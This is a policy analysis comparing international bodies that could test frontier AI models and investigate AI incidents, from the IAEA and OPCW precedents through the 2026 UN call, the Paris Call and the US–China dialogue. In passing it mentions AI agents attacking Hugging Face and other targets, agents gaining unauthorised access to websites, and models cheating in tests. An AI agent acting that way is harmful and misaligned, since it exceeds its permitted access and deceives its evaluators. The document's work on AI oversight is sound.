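| Response and Assistance Network of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A state requests help in a nuclear or radiological emergency | The requesting state reimburses costs unless the helper waives them | The requesting state directs the work on its territory | Occasional missions, for example to Peru in 2012 after a radiation accident |
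| Cyber Rapid Response Teams of a group of EU countries | A member state, an EU body or a partner country requests help | Participating countries supply and pay their own experts | The requester invites the team, and participants decide whether to send it | Activated for Ukraine in February 2022, later missions to Moldova |

The need for a host government's consent can delay even a well-established organisation. In January 2021, members of a WHO team due to study the origins of Covid-19 had already set off when it emerged that China had not finalised their permission to enter.

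The full analysis takes time in these fields too. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to send a technical team, under a different procedure from the rapid mission. The team collected samples about two and a half weeks after the attack, and the OPCW published its summary after 39 days, on 12 April. METR's 44 days don't look slow by comparison, especially since nobody had prepared a procedure for its investigation.

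The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a deadline for the first finding in urgent cases. When a member asks for assistance under Article X, the OPCW's Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally report to the Executive Council within 72 hours. METR finished its first draft about 72 hours after its agreement with OpenAI. A 72-hour deadline for a first finding therefore seems achievable for AI too, if access is already in place.

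### What carries over to a model that a company holds

The Network could easily copy the IAEA's system of registering help in advance. States tell the agency what they can provide, such as radiation measurements or medical treatment, so nobody has to search for it during an emergency. Members of the Network could register cyber ranges, language skills or computing power. The WHO's division of costs would also suit small institutes, which could lend a specialist for a few weeks without paying for the trip. The cyber teams bring experts from several countries together before an emergency, and AI testers would need to do the same if they were to share one set of tools.

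Distance matters less for AI than for chemical investigations because testers can often use a model remotely, while a chemical team has to travel to the samples. Software records can also be copied exactly, so two institutes could analyse the same logs at the same time and compare their findings. But remote access isn't always enough, since METR's team analysed the raw data on OpenAI's premises.

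The biggest difference from the other four fields is whose consent a team needs. In those fields, the state that asks for help usually controls the place where the team will work. In an AI incident, the victim and the holder of the evidence can be different companies in different countries. Hugging Face could have invited a team to examine its own servers, but only OpenAI could show anyone the agents' reasoning and which other targets they had tried. Similarly, a state whose hospitals had been attacked by a foreign company's agents could invite experts from the Network and still learn little about the cause, because the company would hold that evidence.

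An AI team would therefore need the developer's agreement as well as the affected state's invitation. After the interruption of British access in September, it would be unwise to count on an American developer agreeing without the US government's consent. None of the four precedents solves this problem, because they all work by invitation and lack an inspectorate's right of entry. The best substitute for that right is consent in advance. Developers could sign standing agreements that specify which events would give a team access, which records it would see and how soon access must begin. Their home governments could approve the team's members at the same time.

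An AI team would also be busier than most of the teams it would be modelled on. If the lead on Epoch's index changes hands every seven weeks, the team would have about seven new leading models to assess each year, as well as incidents, of which there were several in the summer of 2026 alone. With such frequent work, the team would stay in practice, which is difficult for the OPCW's mission. But employers can't lend the same specialists every seven weeks, so a reserve would need permanent staff to run the routine tests and call in specialists for the rest.

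## Which institution should hold the capacity

A team that tests each new leading model needs a permanent employer. There are six main candidates: the existing Network of national institutes, a smaller club of states, a UN institution, an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a consortium of developers and evaluators, and private auditors that governments recognise. The same five questions apply to each:

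- Can it test a closed model before release, even if the developer or the developer's government would rather refuse?
- Can it give a first finding within days and a full one before another model takes the lead?
- Can it hire specialists and keep them?
- Can it stay independent of developers, and of governments with a stake in the result?
- Does anyone act on what it finds?

### Whether anyone acts on outside findings

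Recent evidence on the last question is discouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues for Harvard's Belfer Center, examines evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It then looks for publicly documented responses from companies and policymakers.

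| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

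The criteria for a credible hazard came from the developers' own safety frameworks, so companies can't easily dismiss these findings as an outsider's worries. Even so, 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%) had no adequate response on record.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as having no response. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a model change or an access restriction, and linked it to the finding. The count therefore excludes faults that companies repaired quietly, perhaps before release. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently. But a government that can't tell whether a company repaired a fault has to test the model again to find out.

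Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action. That count probably misses few binding actions, because governments can hardly impose a legal duty in secret.

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board can't order changes, but the Department of Transportation must answer its safety recommendations in writing within 90 days. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to state by a fixed date what it will change, or why it won't, after which the evaluator would test again. The deadline would need to be shorter than 90 days for a model that leads for seven weeks. Any of the six institutions could work under such a rule,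 but somebody with legal authority would have to impose it.

### The existing Network

The Network's great advantage is that its members already have testers, software and guidance. A new organisation would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and would probably take them from the national institutes.

Its weakness is that it has no power as a group. Each member negotiates its own access, and nobody can make a member test a model or share what it finds. The joint exercises also showed that the members are unequal, since only some ran models. A government without a strong institute gains experience from membership, but no guarantee that anyone will test the model it is worried about.

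Supporters can answer that most of these problems don't require a new institution. A small permanent secretariat could keep a list of who is testing which model, hold the common test code and arrange for a second institute to repeat important tests. Members could also make use of the EU's legal powers. If Singapore's institute found a systemic risk in a model on the European market, it could pass the evidence to the EU AI Office, which can investigate and demand access. One member's finding could then have legal consequences across the EU. (The Commission would still have to decide to act, and developers' agreements with Singapore might forbid sharing the evidence.)

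A secretariat would still need American consent, because most of the leading closed models belong to American companies. Even UK AISI lost access for a time in 2026.

### A smaller club that pools staff

A few states could go further than all ten members are willing to. Britain and Canada have taken a first step with their joint statement from October, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) republished. They plan regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities and on evaluation methods. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They also want interoperable standards, so that each can recognise security practices the other accepts.

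Britain and Canada are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the steps that would create joint capacity. Still, they complement each other, since Britain is strong in testing and Canada in AI research.

Pooling helps small institutes most. Five states that could each hire 15 testers would have 75 between them, enough for separate teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Developers would also find it easier to cooperate with one testing team than with five. The states could use access to their markets as leverage, for example by refusing to let a model go on sale until their joint team had tested it.

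One objection is that a club of American allies would depend on the United States as much as Britain does. If the US government asked a developer to withhold a model from the club, the developer might release it later in those countries, and their companies and hospitals would have to wait for it.

Withholding a model from one British institute cost Anthropic little, but a delay across the combined market of the EU, Canada, Britain and Australia would cost it much more. The EU would be the most valuable member of such a group because it already has a law with fines. No group of states has tried to bargain collectively over access to frontier models, so the result is uncertain.

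*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more radical club, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private project. The allies would be testing models they had helped to build, so nobody could deny them access. But they would also be evaluating their own product, and would need outside evaluators as much as any company does.

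### What the United Nations has

The UN has a scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a discussion forum, but neither tests models. The panel's independent experts, who come from all five UN regions, assess existing evidence. Its *Preliminary Report*, launched on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from economics to human rights. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

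The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN scheduled its first meeting for 6 and 7 July in Geneva so that the panel's report could give governments a common starting point. The second is due in New York in May 2027, along with the panel's next annual report. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, the lead will change about six times between the two reports. The panel also writes shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It released one on AI safety and the loss of human control in September, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

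### The September call for a new institution

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed that the UN go further. The text is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
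- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

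At its launch the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Commission.

The other half, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States, did not sign, and neither did China or India. The countries with the strongest AI developers and the best-funded testing body therefore stayed out. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some governments may have stayed out because they preferred to lead an initiative of their own. Britain wanted to develop safety standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027, and France organised its own declaration in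 November.

The call is also more modest than some headlines suggested. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call isn't binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. Under the call, companies and "qualified evaluators" would test models, while the new institution would set standards and bring states together.

That division of work is the best argument for involving the UN. Countries outside the Network have no reason to accept thresholds that ten governments set without them, and a UN body could give them a say. It could also pay for evaluators in countries that have none. But if the UN tried to test frontier models itself, it would need access to closed models from developers with no obligation to provide it, as well as secure laboratories and highly paid specialists. It would also have to decide which member states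 could see findings that might help an attacker.

The main objection, raised by AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, is that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, while companies carry on undisturbed. The group's director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing laws, and that the threat of prison sentences or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible conduct.

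The EU can enforce its law while the UN negotiates, so the two aren't really alternatives. The objection applies more strongly to waiting for a possible UN body, since a government that postpones building its own testing capacity could go without any for years.

### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is attractive because states agree in advance to admit IAEA inspectors, who check whether the states' declarations about nuclear material are correct. The emergency networks in other fields lack this arrangement.

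Belfield proposes an equivalent for AI, the International AI Agency. It would build on national rules requiring companies to notify their government before training a frontier model, describe their security, report large data centres and share safety test results. Later, companies might also need a regulator's approval for a training run or a release. The agency would align these national systems and check that each works. It would have a second mandate to promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join.

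The agency would enforce its rules through a separate agreement that allowed only states whose systems it had certified to import the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could audit data centres for undeclared training, for instance by sending coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. Inspectors would learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

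This could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield counts 1 to 3 companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Such an inspectorate would be stronger on access and enforcement than any of the other five institutions.

But a chip inspector measures computing power, which is a proxy for the capabilities an evaluator measures. Belfield accepts that the scheme makes much less sense if progress stops depending mainly on larger training runs. An inspector in a data centre also can't see whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. Somebody still has to test the models, and Belfield expects national institutes to do most of that work. The inspectorate would therefore add legal force to the Network's testing, not replace it.

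The bigger difficulty is getting the two most important states, the US and China, to join. The threat of losing chip imports works on countries that need them. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and China is trying to replace them with its own, so these two states have the least to lose by staying out.

Belfield proposes that the agency start small and grow in five phases: evaluations of frontier models, a stronger Network, agreed safeguards, checks on whether states comply, and finally inspections of data centres. Each phase is useful even if the next never happens. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would double about 11 times in three and a half years.

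### A consortium of developers and evaluators

In 2023, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium that would include AI developers and outside evaluators. They wanted it to address coordination problems, such as a narrow range of evaluators, poor allocation of effort and bad incentives.

Developers hold the models, so a consortium that includes them could get access by agreeing on terms. It could settle confidentiality rules and set up secure accounts once for all its members, and its evaluators could start while a model was still in training. It might also get access to internal models, which laws that apply only on release do not cover. Companies already have a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members first assess a model's capabilities and then the measures that limit its risks.

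The companies being evaluated would help run the consortium that evaluates them. They could steer evaluators towards harmless questions, or leave the consortium when a result threatened a release. The limits that OpenAI placed on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack show how much power even a cooperative developer has over an outside inquiry.

Good rules could reduce this influence. Developers could pay a fixed levy instead of a fee for each test, and a separate board could assign evaluators at random, so that no company chose its own. Evaluators could have the right to publish after a set delay, with only dangerous details removed. But if developers can leave whenever they like, the rules last only as long as all of them find membership convenient. A law that made membership a condition of selling a model would solve that problem and make the consortium a regulated body, with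 most of the advantages and delays of one.

### Private auditors that governments recognise

Governments could instead set a standard, license private firms that meet it and require developers to hire one of them. Company accounts are audited in roughly this way. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders scrutinise AI less rigorously than consumer products, corporate finances or food supply chains, although frontier AI is becoming critical infrastructure.

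Private firms can pay market salaries, specialise and expand without waiting for a public budget. A licence that several governments recognised would save a developer from repeating similar tests in each country. Government testers could then concentrate on questions that require secret information, such as whether a model would help with a nuclear weapon.

An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to keep that developer happy, and the developer can look for a more lenient auditor. METR's disclosure about its relations with companies and Accenture's commercial ties with Anthropic show that these conflicts already exist. Financial auditing had the same weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States set up a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors.

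A similar board for AI could assign auditors to developers, set their fees and repeat a sample of their tests. It would need its own testers, computers and model access to repeat those tests, so governments would still have to pay for a public testing body even with private auditing. Countries too poor to check an audit would have to trust whoever licensed the auditor.

Some companies may accept compulsory pre-release checks in a narrow area. French President Macron announced in November that companies would agree to the principle of a "pre-audit" and "pre-certification" of models before children use them, as Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports. If that works for child safety, governments will find it easier to ask for the same checks in cybersecurity.

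### How the six compare

The entries in this table are judgements from the evidence so far, not measurements.

| Institution | Access | Speed | Skilled staff | Independence | Action on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Each member negotiates alone | Fast in the strongest institutes, slow as a group | Strong in Britain, uneven elsewhere | Good towards developers, weaker towards the US | Only the EU has legal powers over general-purpose models |
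| Smaller club | More bargaining power, but the US can still interfere | Fast, if one team serves all members | Good, if members lend their best people | Similar to the Network | Members could write a duty to respond into national law |
| UN institution | None at present | Slow | Hard to attract testers | Broad membership, but open to political pressure | Political weight, no enforcement |
| IAEA-style inspectorate | Strongest, if the US and China join | Fast once running, but slow to create | Needs inspectors as well as testers | Good, if no single state controls it | Could cut off chip imports |
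| Consortium | Easy while developers agree | Fast | Good | Weakest | Private repairs, little outside control |
| Recognised auditors | As deep as the licensing law requires | Fast | Can grow quickly | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Depends on the licensing government |

No institution does well on all five questions. The bodies that could start soon have little power to demand access, while an inspectorate with strong powers could take decades to set up. It makes sense to build the testing team now, in a group of willing states inside the Network, and to add legal powers as governments agree to them. If a stronger international body comes later, it will need that team. The UN is better suited to deciding what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, since other countries would give little weight to a warning from six rich ones.

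Private auditors and a consortium fit best as additions to government capacity. They can provide people and access that governments lack, but a government needs its own testers to know whether to believe what the auditors or consortium report.

### What governments and companies say they want

The United States prefers voluntary arrangements, such as its testing centre's agreements with developers. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, reported that before his September summit with President Xi Jinping of China, President Trump opposed new regulatory limits that might slow AI development but insisted that American authorities could step in when necessary. The site contrasted his position with China's emphasis on keeping advanced systems under human control. China did not sign the September call, although the call's wording is close to this stated aim.

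Europe's leaders haven't treated its existing binding rules as a reason to avoid international commitments. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call, which asks for a possible new institution. Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that France would support European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. AlgorithmWatch, rather than the Commission, argues that governments should enforce existing law before negotiating new law.

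Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports more exchange between countries on assessing risks. But she stressed that states may supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). That position fits a network of national institutes much better than an inspectorate.

Some developers ask for more international control than their own government does. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also called for evaluation and verification systems that keep pace with AI development, so that states can see what frontier models can do and check one another's promises. Third, he proposed common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and a system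 for reporting serious incidents.

These proposals would help governments and Anthropic's competitors verify its claims, but they would also bind those competitors. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, which shows that general support for evaluation doesn't guarantee access to a particular model.

### The Paris Call

Macron brought about 50 participants together on 9 November, in person and by video. They included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and executives from seven companies. The meeting produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed.

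ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes commitments by governments, developers and researchers to set up a common framework for evaluating risks, drawing on the Network's work. The tests will focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Developers promise to build in ways to shut their systems down and to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them.

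The repository could become the most useful part. If it recorded each developer's response next to the finding, readers could learn whether a company had fixed a fault without searching through hundreds of reports. But the published commitments don't require developers to respond, and they leave open who will run the repository and how much access is enough.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objects to the declaration's lack of enforcement. Libnanews adds that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties. The criticism is fair, since a company that breaks its promise risks only embarrassment. Still, the declaration has signatures from the companies that hold the models, which the September call lacked, and a government can quote a public promise when it asks for access. The participants also agreed to study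 a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

### The US–China dialogue

After the summit, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for AI incidents. These bypass the UN and the Network, and may be the most important development since the September call. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "in November".

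Bessent confirmed in November that the two countries had set up the dialogue. He said they also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. That would give American and Chinese officials a place to discuss evaluation, which the Network can't provide while China is outside it. Sputnik's report gives no date for a November round, and expecting to exchange practices is still far from running a joint test.

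The incident channel needs much more work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutes. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's narrower threshold, most of the incidents that evaluators caused in 2026 might not have led to a warning.

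Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, believes the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the US and China allow. Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share America's lead in AI with China. A detailed test of dangerous abilities can also reveal what a state knows about weapons or about weaknesses in its own networks.

The two governments could begin with subjects that require them to reveal little. They could agree on how to score a run in which a model cheats, how to keep an agent inside a test environment, and what a first incident report should contain. Both could then test the same open-weight model and compare results, without either giving the other access to a closed model.
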